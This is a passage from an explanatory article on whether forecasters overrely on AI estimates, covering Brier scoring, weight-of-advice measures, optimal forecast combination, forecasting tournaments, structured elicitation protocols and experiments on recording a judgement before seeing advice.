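# Overreliance on AI advice in expert forecasting, and whether recording a judgement first reduces it

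## How forecasts are scored and how reliance on advice is measured

Judgmental forecasting means estimating how likely a future event is by weighing the evidence oneself, where no single statistical model settles the matter. Analysts in governments, banks and companies do it for a living. Volunteers do it on public sites such as Good Judgment Open, where anyone can estimate the probability of world events and later see how accurate they were. Many forecasters now also see an AI system's estimate while forming their own, which can correct a mistake or introduce one. Overreliance means following the AI's estimate when it is wrong or giving it more weight than its accuracy warrants, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right or giving it too little weight.

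Suppose an analyst has to estimate how likely a central bank is to cut its main interest rate before the end of March. On the evidence alone she would put the chance at 40%, but an AI system's estimate is 70%. Moving toward 70% will make her forecast more accurate if the AI estimate reflects evidence she missed and less accurate if it rests on a misreading, and she cannot tell which at the time. If she sees the AI estimate before settling on her own, she may never form the 40% estimate at all.

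In recording first, a forecaster whose own estimate is 40% writes it down as a simple precaution before she sees the AI's estimate of 70%, and then revises it or leaves it. In advice first, she sees the AI's estimate before forming or writing down her own. To find out which order leaves forecasters more accurate, a researcher needs to score probabilities and measure how far the advice moved people, and both measures are easy to misread.

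### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0% to 100%, for the chance that a stated event will happen. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a central bank will change its interest rate and the bank does not, the forecast was not necessarily a mistake, since about three in ten of the events that a good forecaster puts at 70% can be expected not to happen.

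Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she puts at 70% happen, and about 20% of those she puts at 20%. Calibration is a weak test on its own. If 30 out of 100 events will happen, a forecaster who puts every event at 30% is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which 30 will happen.

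The Brier score is the squared error of a probability forecast, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. There are two versions. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, a post for the Forecasting Research Institute, square the gap between forecast and outcome once, so scores range from 0 to 1. The scoring rule in Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* also adds the squared error on the "no" side, so scores range from 0 to 2. Ferreiro, Deroy and Bahrami (2023), in *Compromising improves forecasting*, used this two-sided version on data from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that Good Judgment Open grew out of.

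| Forecast | Outcome | One-sided score | Two-sided score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | happens | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 80% | does not happen | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 70% | happens | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 50% | either | 0.25 | 0.50 |

For a yes/no question, the two-sided score is exactly double the one-sided score, so a 0.16 in one paper is comparable to a 0.16 in another only if both use the same scale.

Because errors are squared, a forecaster always gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. If she believes the chance is 70%, she can expect a one-sided score of 0.21 if she reports 70%, and 0.25 if she exaggerates to 90%. Taking the square root of the one-sided score converts it back into probability points. The score of 0.086 that Kučinskas and colleagues give for superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in scored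 forecasting tournaments) corresponds to an error of about 29 points. This is not quite the average miss, since squaring makes large misses count for more.

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* gives two warnings that apply to any study of advice. A low Brier score does not prove good calibration. A forecaster who says 90% for events that all happen and 10% for events that never do would get a very low score of 0.01, but she would still be underconfident. Scores are also comparable only within the same population and context. Someone who scores 0.05 with an AI's help on easy questions has not outperformed someone who scores 0.15 without it on hard ones.

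### Measuring how far advice moves people

The usual tool here is the judge-advisor experiment, in which a person estimates, receives advice and estimates again. From the three numbers a researcher computes the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

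If the analyst starts at 40%, sees the AI's forecast of 70% and finishes at 55%, she has moved 15 of the 30 points between her first forecast and the AI's, so her weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the AI and 1 if she had adopted its number. The measure works for any quantity. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives an example with a first estimate of 150, advice of 163 and a final estimate of 155, where the weight of advice is 5/13, or 0.38.

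The weight of advice is unreliable when the first estimate and the advice are close. If they are equal, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If a forecaster starts at 68%, sees advice of 70% and ends at 72%, her weight is 2, but this does not mean she gave the advice twice the weight it deserved. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, a study of people estimating flight distances between cities, reports that such overshooting occurs in about 6% of cases in the literature and describes the common fix, which is to set every value above 1 to 1.

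An average weight of advice can also hide how individuals used the advice. Weights tend to cluster at 0 and 1, with others spread in between, because some people choose either their own number or the advice while others blend the two. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues pooled over 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies (*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, 2026 conference abstract). Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people rejected the advice outright more often than they compromised. A mean weight of 0.5 may therefore describe a group in which every forecaster went halfway, or one in which half ignored the AI and half copied it, and the two groups will not be equally accurate.

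On average, people move less than halfway towards the advice they receive. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 129 datasets, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) found that people moved 32% of the way towards advice when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. These averages cover many kinds of estimation task, few of them probability forecasts by skilled people, and not all the advisors were machines.

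### How much weight advice deserves

A high weight of advice is not in itself overreliance. If the AI's estimates are much better than the analyst's, a weight of 0.8 may be too low. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, makes this point against an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, who asked crowd workers to predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI model was 85% accurate, although on the main task it was right only about 60% of the time. Where the model was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than workers who had none, and Rastogi and colleagues attributed this to anchoring bias. Collins notes that where the model was right, workers who saw its predictions did markedly better, and that overall accuracy, which Collins estimated from a chart, was about the same in every group. The workers had good reason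 to heed a source with a stated accuracy of 85%, so their worse results where the model was wrong do not show that they were biased.

To call a weight too high, then, one needs to know the right weight. There is a formula for it, which Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, credit to Bates and Granger's work of 1969. Let h be the standard deviation of the human's errors, a that of the AI's errors, and r the correlation between the two. Assume that neither source is biased, so that the errors of each average out to zero. A final estimate that puts weight w on the AI and 1 − w on the human then has an error variance of

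w²a² + (1 − w)²h² + 2w(1 − w)·r·h·a

and the weight that makes this as small as possible is

w = (h² − r·h·a) / (h² + a² − 2r·h·a)

Suppose the analyst's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 15, and the correlation between them is 0.6. In the formula for the ideal weight on the AI, the numerator is 400 − 180 = 220 and the denominator is 400 + 225 − 360 = 265, so the weight is about 0.83. With that weight, the combined forecast has an error of about 14.7 points, compared with 15 for the AI alone. A plain average of the two forecasts has an error of 15.7, so in this case averaging is less accurate than using the AI's forecast unchanged.

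The correlation drives much of this. With the same two error sizes:

| Correlation of errors | Ideal weight on AI | Error at ideal weight | Error of plain average | Error of AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.64 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 14.7 | 15.7 | 15 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 15.0 | 16.4 | 15 |

When the errors are independent, the weaker forecaster's mistakes often cancel the stronger one's, and even a crude average is a large improvement. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) shows that, in this case, an advisor whose error variance is a third of the judge's deserves a weight of 75%. Choosing the better source outright beats averaging only when the advisor's error variance is less than a third of the judge's. Correlation between the errors reduces the benefit of combining estimates.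 At r = 0.75, the ratio of the AI's error to the analyst's (15/20), the analyst's estimate adds nothing and it is best to use the AI's estimate unchanged. At higher correlations, the formula gives the AI a weight greater than 1, which places the best estimate beyond the AI's, on the side away from the analyst's. If human and AI are equally accurate, the ideal weight is 0.5 at any correlation below 1.

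In probability forecasts, the human's and the model's errors are likely to be highly correlated. Part of every error comes from chance that nobody could have foreseen, and that part is the same for both forecasters. If a rate cut really had a 70% chance and both said 70%, they will miss by the same amount in the same direction whether or not it happens. A human who reads the same news that the model was trained on or can search will also share some of its other errors.

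In the worked example, giving the AI too little weight can add much more error than giving it too much. An analyst who always copies the AI has an error only about 0.3 points above the ideal. An analyst who moves 37% of the way towards the AI's forecast, like the average participant facing neutrally described advice in the data of Bailey and colleagues, has an error of about 16.5. That is better than her own 20 but worse than the AI's 15. To beat the AI alone, her weight has to lie between about 0.66 and 1. If the AI's error is instead 25 points, with her error and the correlation unchanged, her ideal weight drops to about 0.24, and copying adds more than 5 points of error compared with the ideal. Copying would be worth much concern only in this second case. The example also shows how much the two rooms of forecasters described earlier differ. With errors of 20 and 15, a room where everyone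 goes halfway has an error of 15.7, and a room split between ignoring and copying the AI has an error of 17.7, although the mean weight is 0.5 in both.

In practice, the analyst has to estimate h, a and r from a record of past forecasts. When two sources are similarly accurate and highly correlated, small mistakes in those estimates can greatly change the calculated weights. With errors of 20 and 19 points, raising the correlation from 0.90 to 0.97 shifts the ideal weight on the more accurate one from 0.75 to 1.32. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that simple averages are hard to beat for this sort of reason. In theory, the ideal weights never do worse than the best single forecast, but weights estimated from data often do worse than an equal split.

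The formula also gives one fixed weight for all questions. A forecaster who can tell which questions the AI has got wrong should give its advice little weight on those and a lot on the others, which could produce better forecasts than any fixed weight. Whether forecasters have that ability needs to be tested, and recording a judgement first is worthwhile mainly if it helps them use it.

### Four tendencies with similar names

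Overreliance and underreliance describe behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that trust is separate from reliance, because a person may distrust a system and still follow it to save time. Four other terms describe tendencies that could produce overreliance or underreliance.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when the advice is good, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake.

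Anchoring is the influence of a number people have already seen on the estimate they make next. In the classic demonstration, which Collins retells, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who had seen 10 estimated 25%, and people who had seen 65 estimated 45%. The wheel gave no information about the answer, so any influence it had was an error. An AI's forecast usually does give some information, so its influence may be justified.

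Egocentric discounting is giving one's own estimate more weight than an equally good estimate from someone else. The average weights on advice of a third to a half that Bailey and colleagues found reflect this, at least where judge and advisor were about equally able. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists several proposals, including that people anchor on their own first estimate and adjust too little from it.

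If that proposal is right, an analyst who records her judgement first is still anchored, but to her own estimate instead of the AI's. Having written down 40%, she may resist the AI's 70% more firmly, whether or not it is the better forecast.

### The missing comparison group

Calculating a weight of advice requires a first estimate, so most reliance studies have tested only people who recorded one before seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance on AI. In 20, participants decided on their own before seeing the advice, and in only 4 did they see it immediately (some papers did both). The review selected experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and several of those measures require a first decision. This partly explains the imbalance, and the true share across all research may be lower.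 Even so, most of the studies that measure reliance most carefully can't show what effect recording has, because they measure how far people moved from a first estimate but not where the same people would have ended up without making one.

The same gap affects yes/no decisions. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures for these: how often people who began with a wrong answer switch to correct advice, and how often people who began with a right answer resist incorrect advice. These are better than measuring only the weight people give to advice, because they separate helpful changes from harmful ones. Both require a recorded first answer.

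An experiment on recording itself needs two groups, formed at random, who face the same questions and the same advice. One records first and the other sees the advice first. The researcher then compares the accuracy of their final answers, separately for questions on which the advice was right and questions on which it was wrong. Here is an invented example with 100 yes/no questions, on 80 of which the AI is right:

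| Correct final answers | Advice first | Recording first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right (80 questions) | 76 | 68 |
| AI wrong (20 questions) | 4 | 8 |
| All 100 questions | 80 | 76 |

On the 20 questions where the AI was wrong, recording a judgement first doubled the number of correct answers. On the other questions it led to eight fewer correct answers, and the group was less accurate overall. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right only half the time, recording first would produce more correct answers than seeing the advice first (62.5 compared with 57.5). At these rates, the two approaches are equally accurate when the AI is right two-thirds of the time. A study that reports only the results for wrong advice cannot show whether recording first helps people reject bad advice or just makes them resist all advice. A result with a weak AI also may not hold with a strong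 one.

Sorting AI advice into right and wrong needs more care when the advice is a probability. Even a perfectly calibrated estimate of 70% ends up on the wrong side of the outcome 30% of the time, and a forecaster who sensibly followed it will look overreliant on those questions. When the analyst moves from 40% to 55%, her one-sided Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.20 if the bank cuts its rate and worsens from 0.16 to 0.30 if it does not, even though she makes the same move on the same information. Probability forecasts therefore have to be judged by their average score over all the questions, whether the advice was right or wrong. Splitting the scores by outcome is useful mostly for seeing where a difference came from.

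A third group that never sees the advice lets the researcher estimate how far the advice-first group moved. If people without advice average 40%, the AI's estimate is 70% and the advice-first group averages 61%, then that group as a whole moved about 0.7 of the way from the no-advice average to the AI's estimate, although weight of advice can't be calculated for any single member. The researcher can compare this with the average movement in the recording-first group. The measure is rough and hides any split between people who copied the advice and people who ignored it.

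Very little of this research has involved skilled forecasters. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested lay people or crowd workers, and many of the tasks were unrelated to the participants' expertise. Such people have little reason to trust their own first answers, but a forecaster with years of scored predictions does, and she may know fairly well how large her h is.

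## Forecasting tournaments and the practice of recording a judgement first

Forecasters build up long scored records mostly by entering forecasting tournaments, in which many people put probabilities on the same events and the organisers later score them. Recording a probability, receiving a score on it once the outcome is known, and recording it before seeing anyone else's estimate are three separate practices, which people often conflate when they cite tournaments as proof that writing a forecast down helps. An analyst who reads an AI's forecast of 70%, enters 65% on a website and later receives a Brier score has a recorded and scored forecast, but she did not record her own judgement before seeing the AI's.

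### How a tournament works

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a tournament among five university-based research groups. Each group recruited its own forecasters and sent IARPA daily probabilities for the open questions. The Good Judgment Project won. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the project's best combined forecasts beat the simple average of its own control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. After the second year IARPA stopped funding the other four groups.

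*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) describes the 344 questions that closed in the tournament's first three years. IARPA wanted wording that left no doubt about what would count as a yes, and outcomes that would usually be known within a year. It also wanted real uncertainty, so it avoided events with a chance below 10% or above 90%. One question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012.

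Fixed rules can produce harsh scores. Another question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn lethal by the end of 2011. The project's best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes had happened in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer with a piece of broken glass. Training and teamwork usually helped, but on this question trained teams averaged 1.44 on the two-sided scale, where 2 is the worst possible score, while untrained people working alone averaged 1.31.

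For each question, a forecaster gives every possible outcome a probability, and these must add up to 100%. Her forecast stands until she changes it or the question closes. The organisers score the forecast that stood on each day and average the daily scores. Suppose the analyst's question about the central bank is open for 100 days. She stays at 40% for the first 60 days, moves to 70% for the last 40, and the bank cuts its rate. Her two-sided scores are 0.72 on each of the early days and 0.18 on each of the later ones, which average about 0.50. The early scores stay in her average after she changes her forecast, so she has a reason to think hard about her first number and to revise it as soon as she learns something.

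*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that most people revised little, with an average of 1.5 forecasts per question in the first year and 1.8 in the second. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) lists frequent updating and time spent deliberating among the predictors of accuracy, although this may simply be because keener forecasters do more of both.

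Forecasters got feedback from leaderboards, which the organisers updated each time a question closed. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions in a year received $150 or, in later years, $250, regardless of accuracy. Forecasters who skipped a question received their group's median score on it, so they had an incentive to answer only when they expected to do better.

After the first year, the researchers also selected the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people in all, as superforecasters and put them into five teams of 12. In the final week of second-year questions, these teams had an average score of 0.07, compared with 0.16 for ordinary teams and 0.24 for trained people working alone. If the first-year results had been luck, the superforecasters should have slipped back towards the average. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*,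 they did not in either of the next two years. The superforecasters had also received a flattering title and talented teammates, and Tetlock and colleagues leave open how well they would have done without the title.

In a like-for-like comparison, the best amateurs beat US intelligence analysts by about 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The institute traced the widely repeated figure of 30% to an unpublished study that used a better method to combine the amateurs' forecasts than to combine the analysts'.

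### What an hour of training did

The project randomly assigned some forecasters to a 45-to-60-minute online course in probability and others to no training. The course warned against overconfidence and taught people to start from a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. An analyst forecasting a rate cut might start with how often the bank has cut rates when inflation and growth were similar to today's. This gives her a first estimate that doesn't depend on the AI. The course also told forecasters to average estimates from models, polls and expert panels where these existed, so in effect it taught them to use advice.

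Moore and colleagues compared how sure people were of the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome occurred:

| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training more than halved an already small gap, mainly by making people a little less sure, and the benefit did not fade over the year. Training also improved accuracy somewhat. In the experiments behind *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), trained forecasters' Brier scores were about 10% better than those of untrained forecasters in the first two years and 6% or 7% better in the next two. When trained forecasters labelled their explanations with the principles they had used, only the use of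 comparison classes was clearly associated with better scores. This is only a correlation, since nobody assigned people to use particular principles.

The project asked people to rate their expertise on each question they answered, and the ratings had little relation to accuracy or calibration. A forecaster can learn from a long record how accurate she is on average, but she may not be able to tell on which questions she should keep her own estimate rather than adopt an AI's.

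### What the tournament compared

Everyone in the Good Judgment Project recorded forecasts and received scores, so the data contain no comparison group for either practice. Indirect evidence that scoring helps comes from comparing the project with Tetlock's earlier study of 284 experts, published in 2005. That study promised the experts anonymity and had no public winners, and they were persistently overconfident, whereas the project's forecasters were overconfident by only about 2 points. But the project's forecasters were volunteers who could update whenever they liked, and half the conditions included training, so the difference can't be attributed to scoring. *Developing expert political judgment* reports that people returning after an earlier year of scored forecasting were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, so practice under scoring did not obviously help either.

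Whether people saw other forecasts did vary. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to work alone, some to work alone but see how everyone else's forecasts were distributed, and some to join online teams of up to 25 who could swap evidence, arguments and forecasts. Here are the average two-sided scores for forecasts made in a question's last week:

| | Alone | Alone, shown the crowd's forecasts | Team |
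| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Probability training | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, people who saw the crowd's forecasts were more accurate than people who did not, and team members were more accurate than both. Seeing other estimates helped individual forecasters, despite the risk, which Mellers and colleagues had recognised, that people would copy a popular number without thinking.

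This is the closest the tournament came to an experiment on advice. The groups differed in whether they saw the crowd's forecasts, but not in whether they had to enter their own first. The crowd's advice was also a whole distribution, which shows how much people disagree, whereas an AI system may give only one number.

The comparison is also limited because it scores individuals, who can improve by moving towards the average of a good crowd without adding anything to that average. Suppose five forecasters each have errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the errors are independent, the error of their average forecast has a standard deviation of about 9 points. If seeing each other's numbers raises the correlation between their errors to 0.6 without changing the size of those errors, that figure rises to about 16.5. Sharing numbers therefore has to make each forecaster a good deal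 more accurate before it improves the group's average. Teams in the project shared evidence as well as numbers, which may be why they did best.

### Private estimates before discussion

Two older and more formal methods require people to record their own judgement first. One is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s to get judgements from groups of experts without letting the most senior or most talkative person set the answer.

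Suppose five analysts are forecasting the rate cut. In a typical Delphi exercise, they don't have to meet. A facilitator sends them the question, and each replies privately with a probability and some reasons. Their estimates are 30%, 35%, 40%, 55% and 70%. The facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, such as the median of 40%, the range and the reasons. Each analyst then reconsiders and privately submits a second estimate. The facilitator may repeat this until the estimates stop changing much, then takes the median or average of the last round as the group's forecast.

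The IDEA protocol adds a conversation. The name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate, and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe it as a modified Delphi procedure. Another of the research groups in IARPA's tournament tested and refined it there. With the same five analysts it would go like this:

1. *Investigate.* The analysts check that they understand the question and look for evidence. Each then privately records the lowest probability she finds plausible, the highest, and her best guess. Our analyst writes 25%, 60% and 40%.
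2. *Discuss.* The facilitator shows everyone the estimates, and the group talks through the differences. The analyst at 70% turns out to have counted a cut at an emergency meeting, which the others had overlooked and the wording allows. The group does not try to agree on a number.
3. *Estimate.* Each analyst privately records a second set of figures. The best guesses are now 40%, 45%, 45%, 55% and 65%.
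4. *Aggregate.* The facilitator combines them by a formula. A simple average gives 50%, up from 46% in the first round.

In the first step, experts give the extremes before their best guess because this order makes them consider how they could be wrong in each direction, and keeps them from anchoring on a best guess and adding a little either side. For quantities such as the number of fish in a river, experts take a fourth step and state how sure they are that the true value lies within their range.

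The private first estimate keeps the group's errors more independent, at least in the first round. Hemming and colleagues also recommend withholding background data until the discussion, because experts may anchor even on irrelevant figures in it. An AI's estimate is a similar kind of background information. If all five analysts read it before writing anything, any mistake in it can enter all five forecasts, and averaging will not remove it. Withholding the AI's estimate until the discussion keeps the mistake out of the first round, although it can still enter the second. The drawback is that the experts begin without information that may be good, and then have to give it enough weight when they receive it.

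Keeping the first estimate alongside the final one also lets a manager review how an analyst changed her mind. If she moved from 30% to 40% after the discussion, the manager can read her reasons and check later whether such changes tend to make her forecasts more accurate. Nobody can tell from the final figures alone whether an analyst reached 65% from the evidence or took it from a colleague or an AI.

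Finally, recording a judgement first lets the organisers score each person on her own work. They need such scores because credentials are a poor guide to who will judge well, while Hemming and colleagues report that past performance on similar questions helps identify the most valuable experts. If people record a judgement only after seeing advice, a weak forecaster who copies a strong AI will have an excellent record, but the organisers will learn little from it about what she would contribute if the AI went wrong.

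The evidence for the protocol is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of recording a judgement first. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues randomly divided 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef into eight groups. Participants made estimates about 14 future physical and biological events on the reef, then made a second round of estimates after feedback and discussion. The researchers scored both rounds against the actual results. Pooled group judgements almost always beat those of individuals, and the second round improved on the first. People can therefore gain from other views after recording their own estimates, but the study had no comparison group that received advice first.

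### Overconfident first estimates

Recording first preserves a person's own judgement, so its value depends on how good that judgement was. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives reason for concern about professionals' judgement. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than forty countries at four military education institutions in Canada, Europe and the United States. About three-quarters were serving military officers and the rest were civilians. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, for a total of 63,130 judgements.

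Statements that the officials rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average one-sided Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated as likelier were true more often, so they did have some knowledge, but overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain of every answer.

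The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were shown. For 280 questions, Friedman wrote two opposite versions, such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS or the reverse, and gave each to a random half of the participants. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 110%. The phrasing of a question can therefore skew an official's recorded first estimate before any advice arrives.

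The training in this experiment took about two minutes. Before answering any questions, 689 randomly chosen participants read that earlier groups had been badly overconfident, saw a chart of those results, and were advised that nearly everyone would have done better by being less certain. Another 643 went straight to the questions. The officials who read the briefing scored 0.274 on average and the others 0.291, where lower is better. About 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. Even so, the officials who read the briefing did worse on average than if they had answered 50% every time.

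The officials gave quick answers to a survey, mostly about present facts. They were even more overconfident on the roughly 2,500 judgements that were forecasts, although those questions may have been harder. Each person took part only once, so nobody knows whether the effect of the briefing would last a week. The officials were also less well calibrated than tournament forecasters. When people in the Good Judgment Project said 95%, they were right about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the officials, most of whom had never had their probability estimates scored. The results are therefore weak evidence about superforecasters, but better evidence about the analysts in ministries and agencies to whom an organisation might give an AI forecasting tool.

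### Calibration and the gains from an AI's estimate

An official who overrates her own accuracy underestimates her error in the formula for the ideal weight, so she will tend to give an AI's estimate too little weight. Someone who underrates her own accuracy will tend to give it too much. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested whether people with an accurate view of their own ability gain more from AI assistance.

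Researchers recruited 732 US residents online and showed each 160 photographs of faces. Half the people pictured were aged 16 to 19 and half were 23 to 26, and participants estimated the probability that each person was over 21. A randomly chosen 493 participants saw an AI's probability for half the photographs, and the other 239 never saw it. The researchers told participants that the AI was more accurate than the average person and less accurate than the best. The AI did better than about 94% of people working alone.

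Participants' judgements of the photographs without AI help provided measures of their ability and calibration. Ability was the share of faces for which a participant's estimate fell on the correct side of 50%. Calibration was the gap between the participant's average confidence and that share, with a smaller gap counting as better. A person who was 75% sure on average and right 65% of the time had a gap of 10 points. About 80% of those working alone were overconfident, and confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 10.6 points.

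AI assistance raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more, about a fifth of the average effect. The standard error was 0.5 points, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger. The model predicts a gain of nearly 10 points for someone with low ability and good calibration, and less than 3 for someone with high ability and poor calibration. Adjusting for scores on a reasoning test barely changed the result.

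Even though they could see the AI's estimate, 68% of participants did worse than they would have by following it every time. So underreliance was the damaging mistake for most participants in this experiment. Less confident people lost more when the AI was wrong, while more confident people lost more when it was right.

This suggests that calibration training may make some analysts rely more on AI, although one might expect it to guard against overreliance. The courses that the Good Judgment Project and Friedman tested worked largely by making people less sure of themselves. If training did the same to an overconfident analyst with an AI tool, she would probably follow the AI more. That would help her if the AI was accurate, but hurt her on the questions it got wrong. People who underrate themselves most need protection from bad advice, and a briefing that tells everyone to be more cautious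 could make them underrate themselves further. They would need feedback on their own results, which might show them that they are better than they think.

This is still inference, because Caplin and colleagues measured calibration but did not change it. Well-calibrated participants may also have been more careful or attentive in ways that a reasoning test doesn't capture, and training would not necessarily give others those qualities. The researchers estimate that perfect calibration would have narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker participants working with AI (those at the 75th and 25th percentiles) from 3.9 points to 2.3. That estimate assumes that calibration causes the gains, and it comes from lay people judging ages from photographs. Superforecasters have much less miscalibration to remove, so they would probably gain less.

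Everyone in the experiment saw the advice first. Training might make recording a judgement first more useful, by helping people tell when to keep their own estimate, or it might make recording unnecessary. To find out, a researcher would have to randomise both the training and whether people see the advice before or after recording an estimate.

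## Two experiments on human advice that point in opposite directions

Years before AI forecasts became common, psychologists ran experiments that randomised whether people saw another person's advice before or after making a judgement. Two of the resulting papers seem to support opposite recommendations. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) found that people were more accurate if they formed an estimate before seeing someone else's. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2011) found that people were more accurate if they could not form an estimate of their own. The first result suggests that the analyst should write down her 40% before she looks at the AI's 70%, while the second suggests that she might do better without forming her own estimate.

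The participants were students and people recruited online, and they mostly guessed ages or the calories in food. Neither paper tested skilled forecasters, but together they show how people treat the same kind of advice with and without an opinion of their own.

### Guessing ages from photographs

Rader and colleagues ran five studies comparing people who recorded a judgement before seeing advice with people who saw the advice first. In one study, 605 people took an online survey and could win a small bonus by guessing the age of a person in a photograph to within three years. Half saw a suggested age before they saw the photograph. The others saw the photograph and made a guess, then saw the suggestion and could revise their guess. The researchers told both groups that the suggestion was another survey taker's answer. It was actually the median guess of a separate group, according to the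 Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, a summary for general readers.

A median of many guesses is usually good advice because a few wild answers don't throw it off. But people who saw the median before guessing were less likely to finish close to it than people who guessed first. Rader and colleagues call this the push-away effect. For example, if the suggested age for a man in a photograph is 41, someone who sees that number before the photograph might think he looks a bit older and answer 45. Someone who first guesses 43 from the photograph might take the 41 as a sign that she is about right and finish at 42.

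People who saw the advice first were less confident in it, which helped to explain why they moved away from it. In another of the studies, they were also more likely to judge the advice unfavourably and to look for further clues. A plausible reason is that they had no guess of their own for the advice to match, which would have reassured them. They had to assess a stranger's number by itself, and it is easy to find some reason why such a number might be a few years out.

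Another experiment, with 1,232 people from an online panel, tested accuracy and included bad advice. Some participants saw a suggestion from the high or low extreme of other people's estimates, such as 20 or 60 for a 40-year-old man. Those who saw an extreme number before guessing anchored on it and were less accurate, while those who had already guessed were less influenced by it.

So the advice-first group stayed too close to bad advice and moved too far from good advice. Both mistakes are consistent with people starting from the number they have seen and adjusting it. People who start from 20 adjust upwards but stop too soon, while almost any adjustment from a good estimate of 41 makes the answer worse. Anchoring experiments tend to use anchors far from the typical answer, where adjusting always helps, so they would hide the tendency to move away from good advice. When Rader and colleagues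 ran classic anchoring tasks with the median answer as the anchor, people moved away from that too.

Overall, people who recorded a judgement first were the most accurate, followed by people who saw the advice first, and then people who got no advice. Recording first reduced both overreliance on bad advice and underreliance on good advice, so it had no apparent drawback in this experiment.

One reason to expect a less clear-cut result with an AI's forecast is that the researchers used the median of people's estimates as the good advice. Most participants' own guesses were probably near the median, so they could accept it without changing their minds much. An AI's forecast is most useful when it accounts for something the forecaster missed, and it may then be far from her own estimate.

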